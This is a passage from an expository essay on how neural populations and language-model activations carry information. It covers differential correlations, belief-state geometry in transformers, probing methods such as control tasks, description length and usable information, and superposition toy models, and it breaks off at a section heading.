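The harmful kind changes the rates in the same pattern as a real change in the stimulus or movement would. Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, call these differential correlations and argue that no others limit the information in a large population. Suppose that the signal reaching our neurons is itself wrong by a random angle with a standard deviation of 5°. The neurons then all respond as if the direction were slightly different, and no decoder can tell that they are wrong. If I₀ is the Fisher information without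 this error and ε is the error's variance, the total is

I = I₀ / (1 + ε × I₀),

which can never exceed 1/ε. The table shows the smallest possible standard error for populations of different sizes.

| Neurons | Independent noise only | With a shared error of 5° |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.3° | 20.9° |
| 40 | 6.4° | 8.1° |
| 400 | 2.0° | 5.4° |
| 4,000 | 0.6° | 5.0° |

We have good reason to expect such noise in the brain because, as *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out, cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and must inherit its noise. By the data processing inequality, the cortex cannot have more information about a stimulus than its inputs do. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons simultaneously and reported signs of this limit in how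 information about a moving stimulus grew with the number of neurons.

The claim that only differential correlations limit information does not hold in general, as *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* shows. According to the paper, the original proof covered only certain patterns of noise. The claim does hold when the neurons are sampled in varying numbers from one fixed population.

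### Codes for whole distributions

The population vector gives a single direction, but the rates contain more than that. Suppose that all directions were equally likely before the reach. For our four neurons, Bayes' rule then gives

ln P(direction given rates) = constant + 0.4 × L × cos(angle between the direction and the population vector),

where L is the length of the population vector and ln is the natural logarithm. In the noisy reach above, L is 24, and a direction 30° away from the vector is 28 per cent as probable as the vector's own direction. If the vector were half as long, the figure would be 53 per cent. The length of the vector therefore indicates how certain the direction is.

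Richard Zemel, Peter Dayan and Alexandre Pouget proposed in 1998 that a population of neurons encodes a whole probability distribution over the quantity, not a single value. This matters most when the distribution has two peaks. If we had only the east neuron, firing at 28, the most probable directions would be 37° north and 37° south of east, but decoding by vote would give due east.

In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Pouget showed that calculating with such codes can be simple. Suppose a second set of four neurons, with its own independent noise, responds to the same movement. If we add the rates of the two sets, neuron by neuron, and apply the formula to the totals, we get the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the two pieces of evidence together. Ma and his colleagues showed that this works for a family of noise distributions similar to the noise of cortical neurons,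 where variance grows with average rate.

Researchers still dispute whether brains calculate with distributions in this way. The hypothesis also needs careful wording, because any activity gives an outside observer a probability for each state of the world. For someone who has seen our table, the language unit's firing gives French a probability of 0.9, but no part of the activation has the value 0.9. Saying that a population encodes a distribution makes the stronger claim that one simple rule recovers the probabilities from the activity every time.

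### Belief distributions in transformers

Researchers have found codes of this kind in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers use hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between several states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. These states are different from a language model's hidden states.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows the cycle but not where it starts can work out how probable each position in it is. After "0 1", the next digit must be the random one. After "1 0", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Each list of probabilities is called a belief state, and the observer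 updates it by Bayes' rule:

new belief = (old belief × T) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T).

Here T is a table of the probabilities that each state emits the token just seen and moves to each other state.

In this example, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after "0 1", after "1 0" and at the start, before any digits have appeared. But the probability that the digit after next is 0 is 1 after "0 1", 1/4 after "1 0" and 1/2 at the start. An observer who wants to predict well in the long run must therefore distinguish between the three beliefs.

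To test whether transformers do this, Shai and his colleagues trained one on a source with three states. They calculated the ideal observer's belief for every input. Each belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers then fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the three probabilities. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

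Another of their sources emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the next digit equally well. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the transformer closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer kept distinctions between belief states that training on the next digit did not directly reward. These distinctions were spread over several layers and could no longer be recovered from the last layer.

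*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, have the same geometry as transformers. It interprets attention, which a transformer uses to combine tokens, as moving information within the space of beliefs.

A belief about many things at once could need a very large number of dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs they merged into single tokens. One joint belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs would need only 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions in which the activations mainly varied fell to about 10. Even when the processes were not independent, transformers began with separate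 beliefs, although this made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange information, and treats each agent's belief as a component of a belief about the whole system.

These networks were small, and the researchers had trained them on the same sources they tested. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used six existing language models. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov sources, 30 of them designed for the study. Once the models had seen enough of a sequence to predict it well, linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In the main model, the probe was scored on 4,000 positions outside its training set. This mattered because the probe combined 4,096 activations and trained on only 1,000 positions,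 so it could have fitted almost any values at those positions. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs scored extremely low.

A belief state resembles the list of probabilities that Godfrey-Smith took to be a signal's content. A weighted sum of activations approximates each probability in the belief state, so a single activation vector can carry the information that a state is 0.9 probable. In this literature, "belief" means only a probability distribution over states, which may not be a belief in the philosopher's sense.

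### Whether the brain uses what a decoder finds

Brette's *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) argues that talk of neural codes is misleading, partly because the relation between a neuron's firing and a stimulus depends on experimental details that the firing rate does not convey. For instance, if the speed of a movement also changed our east neuron's rate, 28 spikes per second would indicate 37° only while the experimenter kept the speed constant. His reply to commentators, *Neural coding* (2019), argues that a "bureaucratic model of the brain" underlies the metaphor. One of the commentaries, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019), makes the narrower claim that the metaphor is an insufficient guide to building an artificial system that pursues goals in a changing environment.

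The same doubt applies to the population vector. Georgopoulos and his colleagues showed that an experimenter could combine the activity of many neurons to recover the direction of a reach, but not that anything in the monkey did so. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* argues instead that the activity of motor cortex during reaching follows rules for how one pattern leads to the next. Directional tuning might then be a by-product of the process that produces the movement.

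Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if we can decode information from neural activity, we have strong evidence that the activity represents it. The best argument for the dictum applies to linear decoders. A neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so if such a sum is enough to recover the information, a neuron could recover it too.

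They answer that even linear decoders are "informationally greedy" and will use any difference that separates the experimental conditions. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from scans of the primary visual cortex. That area does represent orientation, but in columns of cells narrower than the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. Researchers disagree about what the decoder is picking up, and some of the proposed signals are artefacts of how the scanner samples the cortex.

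Restricting the dictum to the areas where decoding works best is a weak defence, because good decoding is a poor guide to which areas specialise in a feature. One study decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 per cent from an area that specialises in motion. Poor decoding is also a poor guide. In monkeys, scans failed to reveal which face an animal was looking at in areas where single-cell recordings show that face identity is strongly represented.

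Another defence is that if a decoder's output predicts what a person does, the brain presumably uses the information. Ritchie and colleagues reply that an area can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They would accept stronger evidence, in which a psychological model explains how the arrangement of activity patterns leads to behaviour. For example, responses were faster when activity patterns were further from a classifier's boundary between two categories, as a standard model of decision-making predicts.

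Successful decoding doesn't show what format the information is in, either. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, because each form determines the other.

### Noise in brains and exactness in networks

The argument from linear decoders is stronger for artificial networks than for brains. A unit in the next layer literally calculates a weighted sum, and a researcher can record every activation without a scanner's blur. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the next layer could extract the information, though the layer's actual weights may ignore it. (Limits on what a decoder can extract give a separate measure of information.)

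Researchers can also change the activations and observe the effect. Balcells and colleagues altered only the part of the activations that their probes had identified. Changes consistent with the right belief left the predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is better evidence that a model uses the information than a correlation with behaviour. However, the models did not use everything that could be decoded. For most combinations of source and model, a decoder trained on the activations predicted the next letter better than the model did.

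Fisher information is harder to apply to artificial networks. Physical noise makes a neuron's firing rate vary between trials with the same stimulus, whereas a network produces the same activation every time it is given the same text. For the network, the noise term in the denominator is therefore zero, so an exact activation's Fisher information about a continuous input is infinite wherever the activation's slope with respect to that input is not zero. Getting a finite value requires adding noise, as Goldfeld and colleagues did in their experiments, or restricting the decoder.

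An activation varies among French texts only because the texts differ. This variation can act as noise for a decoder that detects French, and so can interference from other features that the layer stores in overlapping directions. The noise can also be correlated between units. Suppose that a second unit, like the language unit, fires on 90 per cent of French tokens, 10 per cent of Catalan tokens and no others. If the two units' errors are independent, then out of 10,000 tokens in each language they fire together on 8,100 French tokens and 100 Catalan ones, so the probability of French is 0.988 when both fire. If the second unit fires on exactly the same tokens as the first, the probability stays at 0.9, and adding a thousand more such units would not change it.

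In the brain, the noise that limits information comes from the neurons and their inputs, whereas in a network the limit comes from the text. After "1 0" in the repeating cycle, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The network receives only the digits, so no activation, however exact, can improve on those odds.

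## Information that a limited reader can use

By the data processing inequality, the layers of a network cannot add information about its input, but they can make information easier to extract. A weighted sum of an image classifier's late activations may distinguish dogs from cats, while no weighted sum of the pixels comes close. Mutual information does not reflect this improvement, because it includes everything a decoder with unlimited computing power could extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are of little use to anyone without the computing power to decrypt them.

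Here, a reader is whoever or whatever uses a signal. We can describe its limits by the set of decoders it can apply.

### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probes estimate mutual information. A probe gives each possible label a probability, and its loss is log₂ (1 / p), where p is the probability it gave to the right label. No probe's average loss can be lower than the uncertainty that really remains once the activations are known, so

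mutual information ≥ entropy of the labels − average loss of the probe.

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advised researchers to use the best probe they could train, however complex. The usual advice was to keep probes simple.

They pointed out an awkward consequence of the proposal. They assumed that different sentences produce different activations, and the later proof that hidden states identify the prompt supports this for decoder-only models. If so, the activations have exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and we know this before training any probe. A perfect probe would measure how fully a sentence determines its grammar, which is a property of language rather than of the network.

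Pimentel and colleagues showed experimentally that real probes are imperfect. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. For Turkish, the probe's remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT's activations and 0.23 bits with fastText. In theory, BERT's activations cannot leave more uncertainty than fastText, because they determine the word and the word determines its fastText list. But with limited training data, the information was harder to extract from BERT. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers needed a rigorous measure of how easily information can be extracted, but they did not supply one.

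### Correcting for what the probe learns

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already asked whether a probe succeeds because of the activations or because it has learned the task by itself. A control task keeps the activations and replaces the labels with meaningless ones. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word one of the 45 possible tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

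A linear probe on the activations of ELMo, another 2018 language model, tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and reached 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the real tags, at 97.3 per cent, but reached 92.8 per cent on the control task's random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

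Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although learning a language partly means memorising words. Another difficulty is that the control score depends on the activations, because the probe has to identify a word from them to look up its random tag, and some activations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels, and describes a probing method that looked the least selective by control tasks and the most selective by another test.

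Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, included the difficulty of learning the probe in the measure itself. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If she treats the 45 tags as equally likely, each label takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits. If she and Bob share a probe that gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, the label takes about 0.15 bits. But Bob does not start with the probe, so we also have to count the bits it takes for him to get it.

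In one version of the method, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. In the other, she sends a small batch of labels uncompressed, and she and Bob both train the same probe on it. Alice uses that probe to encode the next batch, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the activations, the probe can learn it from a few examples, and the later batches take few bits to send.

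On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). But sending the real tags took about 163,000 bits, while sending the random ones took about 267,000. The method that sends the weights also prunes unnecessary units. A probe that began with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers ended with 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

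Description length also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones. Voita and Titov replaced the weights in all of ELMo's layers above the lowest one with random numbers. In a second set of tagging experiments, accuracy on the first of these layers fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the description length under the batch method rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

### Usable information

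Xu and colleagues built the reader into the definition of information. Let V be a class of decoders, each of which takes a signal x and gives a probability to every possible value y of some property. Then

H(Y given X, for V) = the lowest average of log₂ [1 / (probability given to the true y)] that any decoder in V achieves;

usable information from X to Y = H(Y given nothing, for V) − H(Y given X, for V).

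The decoder class V must allow a decoder to ignore its signal, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

Let a and b be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and let h be a unit that outputs 1 only when both bits are 1.

| a | b | y | h | a + b − 2h |
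|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the signal, y has an entropy of 1 bit. The two bits together determine y, so their mutual information with y is 1 bit. A linear decoder calculates a score, w₁a + w₂b + c, and converts it into a probability that y is 1. The scores for the second and third rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores for the first and fourth. The decoder therefore cannot raise its scores where y is 1 without raising them by the same total where y is 0. Moving a probability away from one half adds more to the loss when the prediction is wrong than it removes when the prediction is right, so the decoder minimizes its loss by giving every row a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the signal, so the usable information is zero.

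Suppose that the linear decoder also receives h. The last column of the table is a weighted sum that equals y, so with large enough weights the decoder's loss can be as close to zero as we like. The usable information is now 1 bit, but the mutual information has not changed, because h is calculated from a and b.

Processing a signal normally cannot add usable information, because any decoder for the processed signal can be combined with the processing to make one decoder for the original signal. The data processing inequality fails here because combining a linear decoder with the calculation of h gives a decoder that is not linear and so falls outside the class. Decrypting a message increases usable information for the same reason, since a human reader cannot do the decryption while reading.

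Under this definition, we chose a class of decoders when we put the language unit's activations into two bins. If every firing has a unique value, the exact activation has about 0.069 bits of mutual information with whether the token is French, compared with 0.065 bits for whether the unit fires. The extra information comes from matching each value to the one token that produced it, and a decoder that only checks whether the activation is above zero cannot use it.

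The R² scores for belief states also measure usable information. Xu and colleagues show that if the decoder is a linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of what we are predicting.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases as the counterpart of pointwise mutual information. Unlike the average, it can be negative. For example, when the language unit fires on a Catalan token, a decoder that has learned the unit's usual behaviour lowers the probability of "not French" from 0.99 to 0.1. The value is log₂ (0.1 / 0.99), or about −3.3 bits.

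### How researchers judge probes now

Current work assumes that high probe accuracy is weak evidence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes probing as a way to locate information that a restricted class of decoders can recover, usually followed by causal tests. Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that linear probes are usually at least as selective as more complex ones in recent language models, although Turkish is an exception.

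Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states recover it more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

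Negative results from probes need a separate check, because control tasks test only whether a positive result can be trusted. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes this point and works out when a negative result is informative.

Restricting decoders to linear ones limits them less than it seems. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two numbers through a network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units per layer, a linear decoder could recover both numbers almost perfectly, although the network had learned nothing. They then did the reverse, predicting the activations from the two numbers. In a layer of 1,024 units, the numbers explained 99 per cent of the variation in a trained network's activations (with a training penalty on large weights), but only about 20 per cent in the random network.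 Six vision models fell between the random and the ideal case on such tests. The reverse test is very demanding for a language model, because a token's language is only one of many things that a layer's activations vary with, so a feature could be easy to extract and still explain little of the variation.

Recent experiments also show that the information a probe can decode may differ from the information a model uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but intervening on the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily those that affected the model's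 behaviour.

### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes an experimental test for each of three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and an activation vector must be able to misrepresent the property.

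An ordinary probe tests the information condition. If the probe's loss on new inputs is below some threshold, the inequality from Pimentel and colleagues guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information.

Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention. Nobody can directly observe how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes to represent the ways they might. The experimenter changes an activation vector so that every plausible probe predicts the property with less certainty, while probes for other properties give about the same predictions. If the network used the information, its output should get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. After an intervention on whether the subject is singular or plural, the two should be about equally likely. If the model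 instead switched to "was", the intervention must have disturbed something else.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why an intervention meant to remove information must affect every part of the activations that carries it. Researchers often delete the one direction that their probe uses and check whether the model gets worse. Jiang imagines activations (y, y), in which the same bit appears twice. If the probe reads the first copy and we delete it, a newly trained probe can read the second. The model may get worse if its later layers used the first copy, or perform as before if they used the second, but the information remains in both cases. In small models that tracked the depth of nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced accuracy on the task by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still read the depth perfectly.

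Jiang's alternative, which earlier researchers developed, is to train a probe, delete its direction, train another, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, whereas deleting equally many random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Harding notes that a nonlinear decoder may still recover the property and that the deletions may damage information about other properties.

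To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the activations so that the stand-ins' predictions move towards the truth, then checks whether the output improves. Harding's example is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

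This test can help a researcher choose between "French" and "French or Catalan" as the content of the language unit. Suppose again that later layers respond to a firing by raising the probability of French words, which increases the loss on Catalan tokens by 1 bit. If the content is "French", the 1,000 firings on Catalan are errors, and silencing them should improve the predictions, which it does. If the content is "French or Catalan", the unit's silence on the other 9,000 Catalan tokens is an error, and making it fire there should improve the predictions, but it would make them worse. The test therefore favours "French", but the researcher has to think of both candidates first.

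Harding regards the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. One of the supporting definitions seems too permissive, because it measures how much information a single activation vector carries, relative to a probe, by how certain the probe's prediction is, even if the prediction is wrong. A firing on a Catalan token would then carry as much information about whether the token is French as a firing on a French token.

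### Whether a reader makes information subjective

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's measure. Dretske took information to be independent of minds, so on his view this might look like a step backwards.

However, this kind of observer need not have beliefs. The source distribution and the class of decoders determine the amount of usable information. For example, two bits have no usable information about their exclusive-or when the decoder is linear. Xu and colleagues prove limits on how far an estimate from a sample is likely to be from the true value.

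Dretske's definition was already relative to k, what the receiver knows beforehand, but relativity to a limited decoder is different. Background knowledge changes the probabilities by ruling out possibilities. If a receiver knows that the first bit is 0, for example, the second bit carries the information what the exclusive-or, y, is, because the two are then equal. A limit on decoders leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two bits together determine y, but a linear decoder that receives both still fails, because it gives the second bit the same weight whether the first is 0 or 1. Changing the second bit from 0 to 1 changes y from 0 to 1 when the first bit is 0, and from 1 to 0 when the first bit is 1.

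In the public-key encryption scheme that Xu and colleagues discuss, the encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, so someone who has both lacks only the computing power to work it out. We therefore cannot treat a reader's limits as gaps in its background knowledge, or remove them by tracing them back to earlier signals, as Dretske hoped to do with k. The case also counts against his assumption that anyone who has the information that something is so is in a position to know it.

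Defining usable information relative to a reader has a drawback, because there are many possible readers. Whether a layer has usable information about French depends on the class of decoders, and a researcher can usually find a class that gives the desired answer. This dependence is harmless if we want to know what a particular person or program could learn from the layer. But a theory of what the activations are about needs a better reason for choosing one class over the others.

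### The next layer as the reader

In a network, the next layer is the obvious choice of reader, because it receives the activations and its architecture limits what it can do with them. Harding suggests that experimenters could treat each adjacent layer as the reader and measure how an intervention changes that layer's predictions. By the time the effect reaches the final output, other parts of the network may have compensated for it.

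But "the next layer" could mean more than one class of decoders. Suppose it has units that compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. No single unit can be active for exactly those pairs of bits a and b whose exclusive-or is 1. But if one unit computes a − b and another computes b − a, their outputs sum to the exclusive-or. So the bits have usable information about the exclusive-or for the whole layer followed by a weighted sum, but not for any one unit. If the reader includes all the remaining layers, the class becomes very large and usable information approaches mutual information again. Later layers may also read the activation directly.

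We also have to decide whether the reader is the next layer with its actual weights or with any weights it might have had. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its final layer picked out the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Normally, only a nearly linear step follows the final layer, converting its activations into token scores. So a decoder of much the same kind as that step could use the activations to find the right answer, but the step's actual weights led to a different one.

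The actual weights seem the better choice for a theory of content, since only they explain what the model does with an activation. The wider class of possible weights is more relevant to what a model could learn. Further training that changed only the last step might give that step weights like the probe's, and the model would then answer many of those questions correctly.

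## Whether overlapping features carry determinate information

A reader's limits matter most in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each activation then depends on several features, and it is unclear whether the activation carries definite information about any of them. It might determine that a feature is present but not how strong it is. There may also be no definite answer about which features the layer stores.

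### More features than dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard toy model in 2022, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the research that followed. In the model, a list f gives the strengths of d features on some input, and most of the strengths are zero. A layer with m dimensions, fewer than d, stores the list as

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

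where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and W is the table whose columns are these directions. The model then reads the features back with

estimate of f = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

For each feature, it takes a weighted sum of h, using the feature's own direction as the weights, adds an adjustable number b called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. If every direction has length one, the sum for feature i before the last step is

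fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of fⱼ × the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ) + bᵢ.

The middle term is interference from other features. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero if they are perpendicular. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so some must overlap when d is greater than m.

Interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning each is active on few inputs, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the sum. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias removes small positive interference, although the bias also lowers the estimates of active features. Toy models trained on sparser features represent more features in shared directions.

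A unit can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a layer of two units stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45° to both units' axes. Each unit then responds to both features, but the features don't interfere, and a weighted sum of the two units' activations recovers either feature exactly.

Interference could, however, produce the language unit's counts in our table. Suppose the layer before the unit stores French and Catalan in directions with an overlap of 1/9, and each feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on tokens of its language. The unit reads the French direction with a bias of −0.1, and no other feature affects it. It fires on the 9,000 of 10,000 French tokens with a strength above 0.1. On a Catalan token it receives a ninth of the Catalan strength, so it fires only on the 1,000 tokens where that strength is above 0.9.

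Most of the French firings are stronger than any of the Catalan ones, though. Interference from Catalan cannot raise the activation above 1/9 − 0.1, or about 0.011, and 8,889 of the 9,000 French firings exceed that. A firing above 0.011 is therefore certain to come from a French token. Among the other 1,111 firings, the probability that the token is French is only 0.1. If a later unit ignored activations below 0.011, its firing would carry the information that the token is French, even by Dretske's definition.

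### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that

h = f₁ − f₂.

Shi and colleagues work through this case with features that are either on or off. Letting the strengths vary makes it easier to separate a feature's strength from its presence. Suppose that each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, and that its strength when active is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

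If h is 0.3, feature 1 must be active, because feature 2 can only lower h. Any positive h therefore carries the information that feature 1 is active. It does not carry the exact strength of feature 1, which is probably 0.3 but could be 0.5 if feature 2 has a strength of 0.2. The probability that feature 2 is inactive, so that h equals f₁, is

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.995,

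averaged over all positive values of h. The half is there because h is positive in only half of the cases where both features are active. When h is 0.3, it is certain only that f₁ is at least 0.3 and, most specifically, that f₁ exceeds f₂ by 0.3.

When h is negative, feature 1 is not certain to be inactive, because there is a probability of about 0.005 that both features are active and feature 2 is stronger. When h is exactly zero, both features are inactive, because two independent strengths almost never match. If the features were simply on or off, their strengths would match whenever both were on, so when h was zero there would be a chance of about one in 10,000 that both were on.

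A reader limited to one weighted sum does best by estimating f₁ as half of h plus a constant. That estimate explains only half the variance in f₁, however sparse the features are, because h varies as much with f₂ as with f₁. A reader that estimates f₁ as h when h is positive, and as zero otherwise, is wrong only when both features are active.

| How often each feature is active | 1% | 10% | 50% |
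|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that feature 1 is active, given h above zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that h equals f₁, given h above zero | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| Variance in f₁ explained by the best weighted sum | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance in f₁ explained by the ReLU reader | 99.5% | 94.6% | 60% |

So by Dretske's standard, a positive h always carries the information that the feature is present, but never the information that it has a particular strength. By a graded standard, h almost determines the strength when the features are sparse, and determines it much less when they are common. The table also shows why a low score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

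Sharing the dimension here reduces the average squared error about a hundredfold. If the layer stored only feature 1 and the reader always output zero for feature 2, the error would be about 0.0033. With sharing, the ReLU reader's total error on both features is about 0.000033. Two features that never occur together, such as French and Catalan on the same token, could share a dimension in this way with no error.

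### Several features in a plane

The activations do not always determine whether a feature is present. Suppose three features are represented in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.8, the three sums are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU step recovers the features exactly. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from h.

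If the features are on or off and each is independently on 1 per cent of the time, all three are on for one input in a million. Those inputs also produce a zero vector, so the probability that no feature is on, given a zero vector, is about 0.999999. Because this is less than 1, the zero vector does not carry the information that no feature is on.

Toy models also learn to store five features in a plane, with directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a positive overlap of 0.31, so a feature's two neighbours can together produce the same vector as the feature alone. If both neighbours of feature 1 have a strength of 0.9 and feature 1 is inactive, h is the vector that feature 1 alone would produce with a strength of about 0.56. Once activations are rounded, as they are in a computer, both explanations have a probability above zero, so the vector does not make it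 certain that feature 1 is active. But if each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, feature 1 is active alone about a hundred times as often as its two neighbours are active without any other feature. On a graded account, the vector therefore clearly indicates that feature 1 is active, even though it fails Dretske's condition, which requires certainty.

### Better readers and wider layers

Some errors come from the reader rather than the vector. With three features in a plane, suppose feature 1 has a strength of 0.8 and feature 2 has a strength of 0.2. The sums are 0.7, −0.2 and −0.5, so the ReLU reader misses feature 2. Another reader, sparse optimisation, searches for the list of strengths with the smallest total that would produce h. Here it correctly finds 0.8, 0.2 and 0. It still fails when all three features are active, because it always picks the smallest total, and a list with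 a smaller total than the true one then produces the same h.

The choice of reader also affects how wide a layer must be. Shi and colleagues compare guarantees that hold for every input on which at most k of the d features are active. If a linear reader uses one fixed weighted sum per feature to recover every feature's strength to within a set error, the required width grows nearly as k² times a logarithm of d. With sparse optimisation, a width that grows as k × log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery if the feature directions are suitable, as random ones can be. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width the linear reader needs but only about doubles it for sparse optimisation. In both cases, the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed.

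These guarantees are for the worst case, and a linear reader may do better on average. The gap still matters because the next layer is not a sparse optimiser and may be unable to use information that a sparse optimiser could extract.

The toy model loses information because the possible lists of feature strengths fill more dimensions than h has. But a language model's exact hidden state almost surely identifies the prompt, so by Dretske's definition it carries determinate information about the presence and strength of every feature that depends only on the prompt. Interference then limits only what the next layer can use.

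### Storing a feature and computing one

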